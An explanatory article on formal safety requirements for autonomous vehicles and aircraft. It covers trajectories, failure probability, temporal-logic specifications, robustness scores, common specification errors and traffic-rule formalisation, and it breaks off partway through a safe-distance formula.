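# Logical safety requirements for autonomous systems: checking single trajectories and limiting the probability of failure

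## What are a trajectory, a specification and a failure?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions over time, without a person directing each one. Examples include a driverless truck, a drone that steers around other aircraft, and a software agent that works through a task. The people who build, buy or license such systems set safety requirements for them, and the simplest is "never collide". That requirement can be read as a test that a single drive passes or fails, as a limit on how often drives may end in a collision, or, most strictly, as a requirement that no possible drive ends in one. Logicians, computer scientists and aviation engineers have worked out precise forms of each reading, all of which use a few shared definitions.

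### Disturbances and trajectories

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sets out the vocabulary compactly. A system, such as the software that drives a truck, operates in an environment, which includes the road, the weather and the other traffic. At each moment the two together have a state, which is a list of the relevant quantities, such as the position and speed of every vehicle. A trajectory is the sequence of states s = (s₁, s₂, …) that the system and its environment pass through in one run. Computer scientists also call it a trace, a path or an execution.

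Runs differ because the world varies. Corso and colleagues call everything that varies a disturbance. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, a plain-language companion to the survey, lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples. Each run contains a sequence of disturbances x = (x₁, x₂, …), one for each time step. If the system and the environment otherwise stay fixed, the disturbances determine the sequence of states s, so s = f(x). In practice, f is usually a simulator that takes a sequence of disturbances and returns a sequence of states.

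A disturbance model p(x) assigns a probability to each disturbance sequence x, or a probability density if the disturbances vary continuously. Engineers build the model from expert judgement or recorded data. Together with f, the model determines the probability of each trajectory. These probabilities make up the trajectory distribution, which depends on the stated environment as well as the system.

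In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation while another vehicle cut into its lane. The disturbance was an error in where the truck perceived that vehicle to be. They drew the error at each time step from a bell curve that widened with distance, with a standard deviation along the road of 2 metres at a range of 50 metres. They chose these numbers as an upper bound on the error that a sensor requirement would allow, because measuring real noise would have been expensive. Any probability computed from the model would depend on that choice.

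### Specifications and failures

A specification, usually written ψ (the Greek letter psi), is a rule precise enough to classify every trajectory as acceptable or unacceptable. The simplest mathematical treatment is to define ψ as the set of trajectories the rule accepts. Alpern and Schneider (1985) did this for computer programs in *Defining Liveness*, and the convention has carried over to vehicles. A trajectory s satisfies the specification if it is in the set (s ∈ ψ) and is a failure if it is not (s ∉ ψ).

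A trajectory that violates the specification is a failure, whoever caused the violation. Corso and colleagues give the example rule "the test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians", and either the vehicle or a pedestrian may cause a violation of it. Warner and colleagues counted nine collisions in one set of 300 simulated runs. To avoid four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, which was beyond its brakes. All nine runs are failures, though Warner and colleagues attributed only five to the planner.

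A run that doesn't complete its task is not necessarily a failure. For example, a truck that parks before reaching its destination has not violated "never collide". *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots and other embodied AI in simulation, separates the safety outcome of a run from the task outcome, so a timeout does not count as a safety failure and a robot that finishes its job dangerously does not count as safe. The method's stated limit, which applies to specifications generally, is that it covers only what the simulator can observe. This excludes physical quantities that nobody modelled, long-term effects and normative judgements.

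### Propositions, predicates and connectives

The smallest unit of a specification language is the proposition, a statement that is either true or false at a given moment, such as "the traffic light is red". Many useful propositions come from a predicate that compares a measured quantity with a threshold. For example, "the distance to the other vehicle is at least 3 metres" may be true now and false a second later. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) uses this predicate for a self-driving car that meets a fire truck at an intersection, and requires the predicate to hold for ten seconds.

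Propositional logic builds longer statements out of short ones with a few connectives.

| Connective | Driving example | The whole statement is true when |
|---|---|---|
| not (¬) | The car is not in the oncoming lane. | "the car is in the oncoming lane" is false |
| and (∧) | The speed is below 50 km/h and the headlights are on. | both parts are true |
| or (∨) | The car is stationary or the road ahead is clear. | at least one part is true |
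| implies (→) | If a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car is stationary. | the "if" part is false, or the "then" part is true |

Only "implies" tends to surprise people, because the example in the table is true whenever the crossing is empty, even if the car is travelling at 100 km/h. A test programme that never puts a pedestrian on the crossing will therefore show perfect compliance.

Each of these statements describes a single moment. Turning them into a rule about a whole trajectory requires words such as "always" and "eventually", which temporal logic provides.

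### Two aircraft

Aviation has a standard example. Let h be the horizontal separation between two aircraft in feet and v the vertical separation. Simulation engineers define a near mid-air collision as a moment at which

(h < 500) ∧ (v < 100).

The specification ψ is that no such moment occurs, so at every moment either h is at least 500 or v is at least 100. A failure requires both h to be below 500 and v to be below 100. If either were enough, one airliner crossing a thousand feet above another would count as a failure.

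Suppose two aircraft approach each other from 6,000 feet apart, with an altitude difference of 80 feet. One climbs, and twenty seconds later they pass 300 feet apart both horizontally and vertically. Vertical separation was below its threshold at the start, and horizontal separation was below its threshold at the end. The trajectory is acceptable if the two separations were never below their thresholds at the same moment. If the pilot had climbed too late and the aircraft had passed with 90 feet of vertical separation, the trajectory would have been a failure.

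The numbers are conventions, which Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues trace in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* to a 1983 safety study of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. People with first-hand knowledge of that study told them that aircraft size was a main consideration, with some rounding to suit the altimeters. For incident reports, the US Federal Aviation Administration instead defines a near mid-air collision as a loss of 500 feet of separation, with no separate vertical figure. The two aircraft that passed 300 feet apart both horizontally and vertically were about 424 feet apart in a straight line, so their encounter is acceptable under the simulation definition but a near mid-air collision under the reporting one.

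Both definitions stand in for real collisions, which are so rare that a simulation yields too few of them for good statistics. According to Weinert and colleagues, the aviation community generally assumes that near mid-air collisions happen at least ten times as often.

### Safety and liveness

The rule for the two aircraft is what computer scientists call a safety property, which requires that some "bad thing" never happens. In Alpern and Schneider's exact definition, if a trajectory violates a safety property, the violation has occurred by some identifiable point, and no continuation can repair it. Once the aircraft have been within both thresholds at the same time, nothing the pilots do can make the trajectory acceptable.

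A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, such as "the truck eventually reaches its depot". Any finite beginning of a trajectory can be continued so that the property holds. A truck that has stood in a lay-by for a week has therefore not violated the property, because it may still reach the depot. With a deadline, as in "the truck reaches its depot within an hour", the requirement becomes a safety property in the technical sense, because if the truck has not arrived after an hour, the violation is permanent.

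Many requirements have both a safety part and a liveness part. On the usual logical reading, "the car stays stationary until the light turns green" requires that the car not move too early, which is the safety part, and that the light eventually turn green, which is the liveness part. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way into a safety property and a liveness property that must both hold. The division matters for testing because every test stops after a finite time. As Corso and colleagues point out, a concrete counterexample can show that a safety property is violated, but showing that a liveness property is violated takes a formal argument.

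### Failure probability and three different claims

Given a specification and a trajectory distribution, the failure probability is the probability that a trajectory drawn from the distribution violates the specification. Corso and colleagues write it as an expected value:

P(failure) = E[ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} ].

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. Its average over all disturbances, weighted by their probabilities, is the probability of failure.

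A toy version of the aircraft encounter makes the sum visible. Suppose that a warning sounds in the cockpit and that only three things can follow. The pilot responds promptly with probability 0.90, late with probability 0.09, and not at all with probability 0.01. Suppose also that only the missing response leads to a near mid-air collision. Then

P(failure) = 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

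Three claims about this encounter are easy to run together:

- This trajectory is acceptable. (For the prompt pilot, true.)
- Every possible trajectory is acceptable. (False, because the pilot may not respond.)
- At most 2 per cent of trajectories, weighted by probability, are unacceptable. (True, though a limit of 0.1 per cent would make it false.)

If less attentive pilots raise the chance of no response from 1 to 5 per cent, the 2 per cent limit no longer holds, even though the aircraft, the warning system and the formula are unchanged. The prompt pilot's trajectory is still acceptable, and the claim about every trajectory is still false.

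Published research makes all of these claims, and the wording does not always make clear which one is meant. Alpern and Schneider say a program has a property when every one of its executions is acceptable, which is the all-trajectories claim. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* makes such a claim about the car and the fire truck. The car keeps its 3 metres for every disturbance to its velocity up to a computed maximum of about 2.09. The guarantee is for a simplified model of the vehicles and does not cover larger disturbances.

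Evaluations of airliner collision avoidance mostly estimate the probability of failure. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) drew 500,000 sample encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic, simulated them with various combinations of onboard equipment and pilot response, and computed rates of near mid-air collision for a new version of TCAS. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in a proposal to amend its rules that a successor system, ACAS Xa, would reduce the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20 per cent. That figure compares two failure probabilities and does not guarantee that any particular pair of aircraft will avoid a near mid-air collision.

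The all-trajectories claim is the strongest of the three. If it is true, each single trajectory is acceptable and the failure probability is zero. However, a failure probability of zero does not guarantee that every trajectory is acceptable. When a disturbance such as wind speed varies continuously, any one exact value has probability zero but can still occur, so a system that fails only at that value can fail even though its failure probability is zero.

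### Three validation tasks

NASA uses "verification" to mean proving that a finished product conforms to its requirements, and "validation" to mean checking whether the product does what the customer intended in the environment where people will use it.

Corso and colleagues use the word "validation" for testing full-scale prototypes in simulated operating conditions, and they divide the work into three tasks. The first is falsification, which means finding any sequence of disturbances x for which f(x) ∉ ψ. A single failure refutes the claim that all trajectories satisfy the specification, but a search that finds no failure doesn't prove the claim, because it may have missed one.

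Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest p(x). Finding a failure this way also disproves the claim that every trajectory satisfies the specification, and it helps engineers decide which failure deserves attention first. It does not give them the failure probability, because many less likely failures can have a higher combined probability than the most likely one. To check a probability limit, they need the remaining task, failure probability estimation, which attempts to compute P(failure) itself.

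All of these tasks require checking whether each simulated trajectory lies in ψ, but they normally cannot be used to prove that all trajectories are acceptable. Corso and colleagues exclude such proofs, known as formal verification, from their survey. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both approaches, including methods that sample a system's runs and methods that compute which states it can reach.

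The truck experiment shows how much the answers can differ. Warner and colleagues ran about 2,000 simulations with noise drawn at random from their model, and the truck never collided. They then used adaptive stress testing, which rewards a learning algorithm for causing collisions with noise that is as probable as possible. In 300 runs it caused a collision 94.6 per cent of the time. A second algorithm, which learns to generate a varied set of failures, caused one 3.1 per cent of the time.

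So the claim that this truck never collides under the assumed noise is false, even though 2,000 runs had produced no collisions. The 94.6 per cent figure measures how good the algorithm had become at picking harmful noise, not the truck's probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing is designed to find likely failures, but the second algorithm found collisions that were on average more probable under the noise model.

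Estimating the probability of failure requires a different kind of argument, because a finite number of runs never reveals it exactly. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) treats each simulated landing as a success or a failure with an unknown underlying success rate, and warns that the observed rate alone does not show how uncertain the true rate is. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) defines the goal with two numbers, a bound ε on the failure probability and a confidence 1 − β with which the bound holds.

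## How does temporal logic state "never collide" for one trajectory?

Temporal logic adds a few operators to propositional logic so that a formula can describe a whole sequence of states. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) adapted it from an existing logic of tenses to prove properties of computer programs, including those that are not supposed to stop, such as operating systems. His definition of a system also covers a program that drives a robot, provided that the system changes in discrete steps.

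### The operators of linear temporal logic

Pnueli used two operators, "always" and "eventually". The current standard form of linear temporal logic (LTL) also has "next" and "until". In the table, φ stands for any formula and t for a moment in the trajectory s = (s₁, s₂, …).

| Formula | Read aloud | True at moment t when |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next φ | φ is true at moment t + 1 |
| □φ | always φ | φ is true at t and at every later moment |
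| ◇φ | eventually φ | φ is true at t or at some later moment |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | φ₁ until φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some moment t′, either t or later, and φ₁ is true at every moment from t up to but not including t′ |

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trajectory's first moment. Suppose a traffic light is red at moments 1 and 2 and green from moment 3 on. At moment 1, "next red", "eventually green" and "red until green" are all true, and "always red" is false.

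One operator can also contain another. Pnueli's main example has the pattern □(request → ◇granted), which means whenever a program requests something, the system eventually grants it. "Never collide" has the simpler form □¬collision, or "always not collision".

*Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) notes that some definitions of "until" require φ₁ to still be true at the moment φ₂ becomes true. The choice of definition determines whether a car waiting at a junction may enter at the moment the junction clears or only afterwards.

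### Adding seconds and measurements

These operators specify the order of events but not the time between them. Pnueli asked whether a system would respond within microseconds, milliseconds or ten seconds, but set the question aside. Requirements for a vehicle need time limits, because a truck that brakes only after a crash still satisfies "eventually brakes".

If time moves in steps, a formula can count them with "next" (○). Bartocci and colleagues write "q follows every p within two to three steps" as □(p → (○○q ∨ ○○○q)). Longer time limits make such formulas unmanageable. In a simulator that takes ten steps per second, "within 100 seconds" would need 1,001 alternatives, the longest with a thousand "nexts" in a row, and changing the step length would mean rewriting all of them. In continuous time "next" has no meaning, because there is always another moment between any two.

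Metric temporal logic, which Corso and colleagues credit to Koymans (1990), attaches a time interval to each operator instead. The formula ◇[a,b]φ is true at time t if φ is true at some time between t + a and t + b. The formula □[a,b]φ is true at time t if φ is true throughout that interval. The formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ is true at time t if φ₂ becomes true within the interval and φ₁ is true until then.

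Propositions in metric temporal logic are still either true or false, but a vehicle's sensors and simulators produce numbers. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which adds a fixed mapping from continuous values to propositions. The smallest unit of STL is a predicate μ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the list of current measurements and μ is any function that turns the list into a single number. For example, "the distance d is at least 3 metres" becomes d − 3 ≥ 0.

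*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds every formula from only "true", predicates, "not", "and" and the timed "until". "Eventually φ" is shorthand for "true until φ", and "always φ" is shorthand for "not eventually not φ".

### Four requirements as formulas

**Never collide.** Let d be the distance in metres from the car to the nearest object.

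□(d > 0)

Read aloud: "At every moment, the distance to the nearest object is greater than zero." For the two aircraft, with horizontal separation h and vertical separation v in feet, Corso and colleagues write the rule against near mid-air collisions as

□¬(h < 500 ∧ v < 100).

Corso and colleagues also give a formula for the requirement to reach the goal within 100 seconds, where g is the distance to the goal in feet.

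◇[0,100](g < 10)

A vehicle can satisfy the requirement "at some moment in the next 100 seconds, the distance to the goal is less than 10 feet" by driving straight past the goal. If it has to stay that close for five seconds, the formula becomes ◇[0,100]□[0,5](g < 10), where g is the distance to the goal in feet.

**The car must brake within two seconds after an obstacle appears.** Let a be the car's acceleration in metres per second squared, and let "appears" be true only at the moment an obstacle comes into view.

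□(appears → ◇[0,2](a ≤ −3))

A braking requirement can be written as "At every moment, if an obstacle appears, then at some moment in the next two seconds the car is braking at 3 metres per second squared or harder." If "appears" were replaced with "is in view", the car would have to keep returning to hard braking for as long as the obstacle remained visible. An obstacle appears when "an obstacle is in view" changes from false to true. Bartocci and colleagues call such a change a rising edge and define an operator for it.

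**Do not enter the junction until it is clear.**

(¬inside) U clear

"The car is not inside the junction until the junction is clear." Because "until" has a liveness part, a car that waits forever at a blocked junction violates this version. Most people would not blame the car. A weaker version allows for endless waiting:

((¬inside) U clear) ∨ □(¬inside).

One version requires the car either to stay out until the junction is clear or to stay out for good. Neither version restricts the car after the junction first clears. This is one of many ways a reasonable-looking formula can fail to express what its author meant.

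Longer requirements combine the same parts. In an example from a later paper by Maler and Ničković, an electronic signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value. Whenever a trigger switches on, x must also fall below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The second requirement is □(trigger rises → ◇[0,600]□[0,300](|x| < 1)).

Some versions of STL can also refer to the past. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) tests a simulated car changing lanes on a highway, using a language that includes past forms of "always" and "eventually". An engineer can use these operators to write "whenever the car enters the junction, it has stopped at some moment in the last five seconds".

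### Recordings that end

"Always" refers to every later moment, but every recording ends. Bartocci and colleagues count "always φ" as true if nothing has violated φ by the end of the recording, and "eventually φ" as false if φ has not yet happened. Other conventions may give the answer "inconclusive". If a truck has 100 seconds to reach its goal and the recording stops after 40, with the truck still on its way, the first convention counts this as a failure even though 60 seconds remain.

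If every interval in a formula has an upper limit, a long enough recording can settle whether the formula holds. Zhao and colleagues give a rule for the required length, which in most cases is the sum of the upper limits of nested operators. For example, checking that a system reaches its goal within 100 seconds and then stays there for five requires 105 seconds of recording. If "never collide" has no time limit, no finite recording is long enough to confirm it, because a recording without a collision shows only that none has happened so far.

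### Robustness: by how much a trajectory passes

A true-or-false check gives the same answer whether a trajectory barely avoids a collision or stays far from one. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) illustrates this by testing two signals against the rule that if a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals satisfy the rule, but one barely does, and a little added noise makes it fail.

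Robustness replaces the true-or-false answer with a number. Its definition follows the structure of the formula. Corso and colleagues cite Fainekos and Pappas, as well as a 2010 paper by Donzé and Maler, for this definition. The robustness of formula φ at time t is written ρ(φ, t).

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(x) at time t, the signed margin |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
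| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| □[a,b]φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b |
| ◇[a,b]φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b |

The minimum suits "and" because both parts have to hold, so the weaker one sets the margin. With "or" one part is enough, and the stronger one sets it. "Always" is in effect a long "and" over moments, and "eventually" a long "or". "Until" combines the two. For each moment t′ at which φ₂ might become true, take the smaller of φ₂'s robustness at t′ and the lowest robustness of φ₁ before t′, then choose the t′ that gives the largest result. (In continuous time a signal may approach a lowest value without reaching it, so mathematicians use the infimum and supremum instead of the minimum and maximum.)

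If the robustness of the whole formula at the start is positive, the trajectory satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the trajectory is a failure. If it is zero, the trajectory could be either. For example, two aircraft exactly 500 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically have a margin of zero and are acceptable, because a near mid-air collision requires a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet. If the definition said "500 feet or less", the margin would still be zero, but the trajectory would be a failure.

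### The two aircraft, in numbers

To find the robustness of □¬(h < 500 ∧ v < 100), it helps to rewrite the formula without "not":

□(h ≥ 500 ∨ v ≥ 100).

The two margins at each moment are h − 500 and v − 100. "Or" takes the larger of them, and "always" then takes the smallest result over all moments. Here is an encounter recorded at five moments, with all values in feet:

| Moment | h | v | h − 500 | v − 100 | Larger margin |
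|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3000 | 50 | 2500 | −50 | 2500 |
| 2 | 1500 | 80 | 1000 | −20 | 1000 |
| 3 | 600 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 450 | 160 | −50 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 900 | 200 | 400 | 100 | 400 |

The smallest entry in the last column is 60, so the robustness is 60 feet. If the vertical separation at moment 4 were 90 feet instead of 160, the margins there would be −50 and −10 feet, and the trajectory would fail with a robustness equal to the larger margin, −10 feet.

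A program can compute this number during the encounter. After each successive state, the lowest margin so far is 2500, 1000, 100, 60 and 60. Innes and Ramamoorthy compute robustness this way, storing earlier results so that each new state requires only a small update.

Fainekos and Pappas prove that the robustness, here 60 feet, is the radius of a tube around the trajectory, and that every trajectory inside the tube gets the same verdict. In this encounter, errors of less than 60 feet in either separation, at any or all of the five moments, could not turn the pass into a failure. The guarantee requires each predicate's margin to be a true distance from its threshold, as it is here.

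The true tube may be wider than the computed one. At moment 3, a failure would require h to drop by more than 100 feet and v by more than 20, a straight-line change of about 102 feet, yet the computed margin is 100. The gap can be much larger. Fainekos and Pappas give the formula "always, x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0". For a signal that stays at zero, the computed margin is zero, although no disturbance could make the formula false. The computed margin is exact when the trajectory satisfies a formula built only from "and" and "always", with "not" applied only to single predicates.

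### Scale and the worst moment

Robustness compares margins as plain numbers, which is awkward when they measure different things. For example, a car may be required to keep at least 3 metres from other vehicles and drive at no more than 50 km/h. At 5 metres and 45 km/h, the margins are 2 and 5, so distance is the tighter limit. If speed is measured in metres per second instead, its margin is about 1.4, and speed becomes the tighter limit even though the car's behaviour hasn't changed.

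Even the aircraft have this problem, although both separations are in feet. A margin of 60 feet is 12 per cent of the horizontal threshold but 60 per cent of the vertical one. Dividing each margin by its own threshold gives these results:

| Moment | (h − 500)/500 | (v − 100)/100 | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
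| 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The robustness is now 0.2, and the worst moment is moment 3 instead of moment 4. The verdict can't change, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change any signs. But anyone using robustness to rank near misses or to steer a search for failures would get a different answer.

Corso and colleagues describe rescaling as a remedy, but it requires the range of each variable, which engineers may not know in advance. They also describe a method by Zhang and colleagues (2019) that measures robustness separately for each variable and uses a learning algorithm to choose which one to work on at each step of a search.

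Another limitation, which rescaling does not fix, is that the robustness of an "always" formula depends only on the worst moment. Two aircraft that come within 60 feet of failure once get the same score as two that fly for ten minutes at that margin. In the original five-moment encounter, the margin at moment 3 could shrink from 100 to 61 feet and the robustness would still be 60. The way robustness responds to changes in the trajectory can also shift abruptly when a different moment becomes the worst. Corso and colleagues list this lack of smoothness among the reasons robustness can be hard to optimise.

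They report that Leung and colleagues (2020) proposed smooth approximations. A common way to smooth a minimum over margins m₁, …, mₙ is

−(1/k) ln(e^(−k·m₁) + … + e^(−k·mₙ)),

where a larger k brings the result closer to the ordinary minimum. With k = 0.05 per foot, the five original margins give about 57 feet instead of 60. If the margin at moment 3 shrinks to 61, the smooth value falls to about 47, so the second-worst moment now counts.

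This smooth approximation makes the sign of the score less reliable. It is always lower than the true minimum, so a trajectory that meets the requirement by a few feet can receive a negative score. Engineers who use a smooth version to search for failures therefore still need the ordinary formula to decide whether they have found one.

### Between the samples

A simulator or sensor records a vehicle's state only at certain moments. Suppose the two aircraft were briefly 480 feet apart horizontally and 95 feet apart vertically between moments 3 and 4. That is a near mid-air collision, with a margin of −5, but the robustness computed from the five recorded states is still 60.

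The timed formula □[1,2]φ requires φ to hold throughout the period from one to two time units after the start. Fainekos and Pappas point out that if no sample falls in that period, the sampled version of the formula is true whatever the system did.

Their remedy is to bound how far the signal can move between samples. Let Δ be the longest gap between samples and E(Δ) the most that the signal can change in that time. If the sampled robustness is greater than E(Δ), the continuous trajectory also satisfies the formula, given some further conditions on the formula and the sampling times. Otherwise, the samples do not in general determine whether the continuous trajectory satisfies the formula.

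The five-moment encounter is far from meeting this condition. Horizontal separation changed by 1,500 feet between moments 1 and 2, so E(Δ) is at least 1,500 feet, but the robustness is only 60. If neither separation can change faster than 150 feet per second, sampling less than 0.4 seconds apart would be enough, provided the robustness was still 60 with the extra samples.

The further conditions ensure, among other things, that samples fall inside every interval in the formula. In one version of the result, a gap between samples of less than a third of the shortest interval is enough. For the two-second braking rule, that means sampling more often than once every two-thirds of a second. A requirement about one exact instant, such as "exactly five seconds later", needs a different version, in which the samples are evenly spaced and one falls on that instant.

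Faster sampling helps only if the signal changes gradually, as a distance does. A sensor reading that switches between 0 and 1 can change completely between two samples, however close together they are. For gradual signals, Fainekos and Pappas also suggest adjusting the sampling rate during the run according to the robustness, so that a monitor could take more samples when the margin is small.

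## Do formulas say what their authors meant?

Faster sampling makes the check of a formula more accurate, but neither that nor checking more trajectories helps if the formula is wrong. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) trace their research on LTL to a talk about robot planning, in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic. Two of them were in the audience and noticed the mistake, but the speaker and the rest of the audience, who knew some LTL, apparently did not.

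### Vacuous passes

Take the two-second braking rule again, with a pedestrian as the obstacle:

□(pedestrian → ◇[0,2] brakes).

Even a car with no brakes satisfies this formula on a road without pedestrians. Such a pass is called vacuous. *LASA* (2025), a method that uses a language model to write security properties for computer chips, defines vacuous satisfaction more generally as satisfaction in which some part of the formula has no effect on the result.

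The definition suggests testing a suspect part by replacing it with "false" and checking the formula again. Here the formula becomes □(pedestrian → false), which is true only if no pedestrian ever appears. If the new formula also passes, the braking requirement played no role in the original pass. Testing a whole formula this way takes roughly one extra check for each part, though it can become much harder when the same part occurs several times.

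Robustness scores don't reveal the problem and can even hide it. Suppose the rule applies when a pedestrian is within 20 metres. The score of an "if … then" statement is the larger of two margins, here the pedestrian's distance beyond 20 metres and the braking margin. If no pedestrian ever comes within 300 metres, the score is at least 280, even if the car has no brakes.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that controls language-model agents, credits the concept of vacuity and an efficient way to detect it to Beer and colleagues at IBM (2001). Vacuity checks have since become standard in commercial model checkers, programs that test a formula against every run of a model. There is no automatic equivalent of vacuity checking for the hand-written checks that control most language-model agents.

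### Useless behaviour and swapped operators

A parked car satisfies the rule "never drive into anything". The usual fix is to require progress too, for example by setting a deadline for arrival. Traffic law contains similar rules. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) lists two from the German road traffic regulations. A driver must not impede traffic by going too slowly "without good reason", and must not stop on a motorway. The first is hard to write as a formula because somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason.

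Another mistake is putting operators in the wrong order. "Always eventually charging" (□◇) describes a patrol drone that keeps returning to its charger, however often it leaves. If an engineer writes "eventually always charging" (◇□) instead, the formula requires the drone to return to its charger at some point and never leave again.

Swapping the operators can change a formula's meaning even when they have time limits. The earlier requirement to reach the goal and stay there for five seconds was ◇[0,100]□[0,5](g < 10). Swapping its operators gives □[0,5]◇[0,100](g < 10). A vehicle that drives straight past the goal after 50 seconds satisfies the swapped version, because at every moment of the first five seconds, it will be near the goal at some point in the next 100 seconds.

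If the formulas have no time limits, both orders may give the same result on a recording. Under the convention that Bartocci and colleagues use for finite recordings, □◇φ and ◇□φ are both true exactly when φ is true in the last recorded state. An engineer who tests only on recordings could therefore use the wrong formula without noticing.

### How accurately people read and write formulas

Greenman and colleagues surveyed people in four rounds. In the first, 90 students on a university logic course wrote questions about LTL and answered each other's. The researchers then gave later groups the questions that had revealed the most misunderstandings. Some questions involved translating a formula into English, and others involved writing a formula to match an English sentence.

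| Group | Errors, formula to English | Errors, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes in ordinary work, since the researchers picked tricky questions. The students also had to answer without the software that would normally check what a formula means. Still, every group did much worse at writing formulas than at reading them, and mistakes in writing are the kind that end up in a product.

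The most common writing error was leaving out "always" (□). For example, a braking rule might be written as "appears → ◇[0,2] brakes" without the □ in front. The formula then applies only to the first moment of the drive, and if no obstacle appears then, it is vacuously true.

Students had trouble with "until" mainly when reading formulas. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud took "red until green" to be true even if green never comes. An engineer with the same misunderstanding could unintentionally fail a car for waiting at a blocked junction. A few students also thought "eventually always red" required the light to stay red from the first moment it turned red, but a light that flickers for a while and then stays red also satisfies the formula.

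Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave their 62 participants a harder task. Participants had to decide whether every trajectory that satisfied an STL formula, not just a single one, would achieve a goal. They did this for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red players. Each participant judged 30 cases, choosing one of three answers: the formula guarantees a win, no plan can satisfy the formula, or some plan satisfies it and loses.

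On average, participants got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas in the pool guaranteed a win, so always giving that answer would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants were usually right about valid formulas but usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss, which is the worse mistake for safety. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they had found a winning plan, instead of looking for a losing one.

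Unfamiliar notation cannot be the whole explanation. Participants saw raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who rated themselves as familiar were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

The participants came mostly from the general public and the game was new to all of them, so 45 per cent should not be read as the error rate of working engineers. The study still undermines the common claim that temporal-logic specifications are interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim or a similar one, and none had tested it on people other than its authors.

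### Translation by language models

Language models can also translate plain-language requirements into formulas. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified this translation as the weakest step in checking an agent's plans. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the models' translations kept the original meaning.

The target language in that benchmark was PDDL, which describes planning problems by listing the available actions and the goal. There is no reason to expect the same figure for LTL or STL. Dantas and colleagues also give most of the review's main claims their lowest certainty rating because each depends on one or two studies in narrow domains. The more transferable finding is that translations tend to be grammatically valid even when their meaning is wrong, so a program that checks only grammar would miss such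 errors.

### Traffic rules replayed on human driving

Traffic rules offer an unusual opportunity to test formulas, because people already drive under the laws the formulas are supposed to express. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues wrote rules for German motorways in metric temporal logic. They collected the relevant statutes and court decisions and restated each rule in precise ordinary language so lawyers could check it. They then defined predicates, such as "in the same lane", and combined them into formulas.

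They tested the formulas on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each trajectory lasted only several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from vehicles ahead | 62.92% |
| Obey speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not overtake on the right | 99.17% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
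| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Form an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.56% |

Nearly two thirds of the drivers broke at least one rule within seconds. Either people often break the law or the formulas demand more than the law does, and the numbers alone cannot settle which. For the distance rule it helps to work out what the formula asks. Let v be the car's speed, v′ the speed of the vehicle ahead, b and b′ their strongest braking, and t the driver's reaction time. The required distance is

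v²/(2b) − v′²/(2b′) + v·t.

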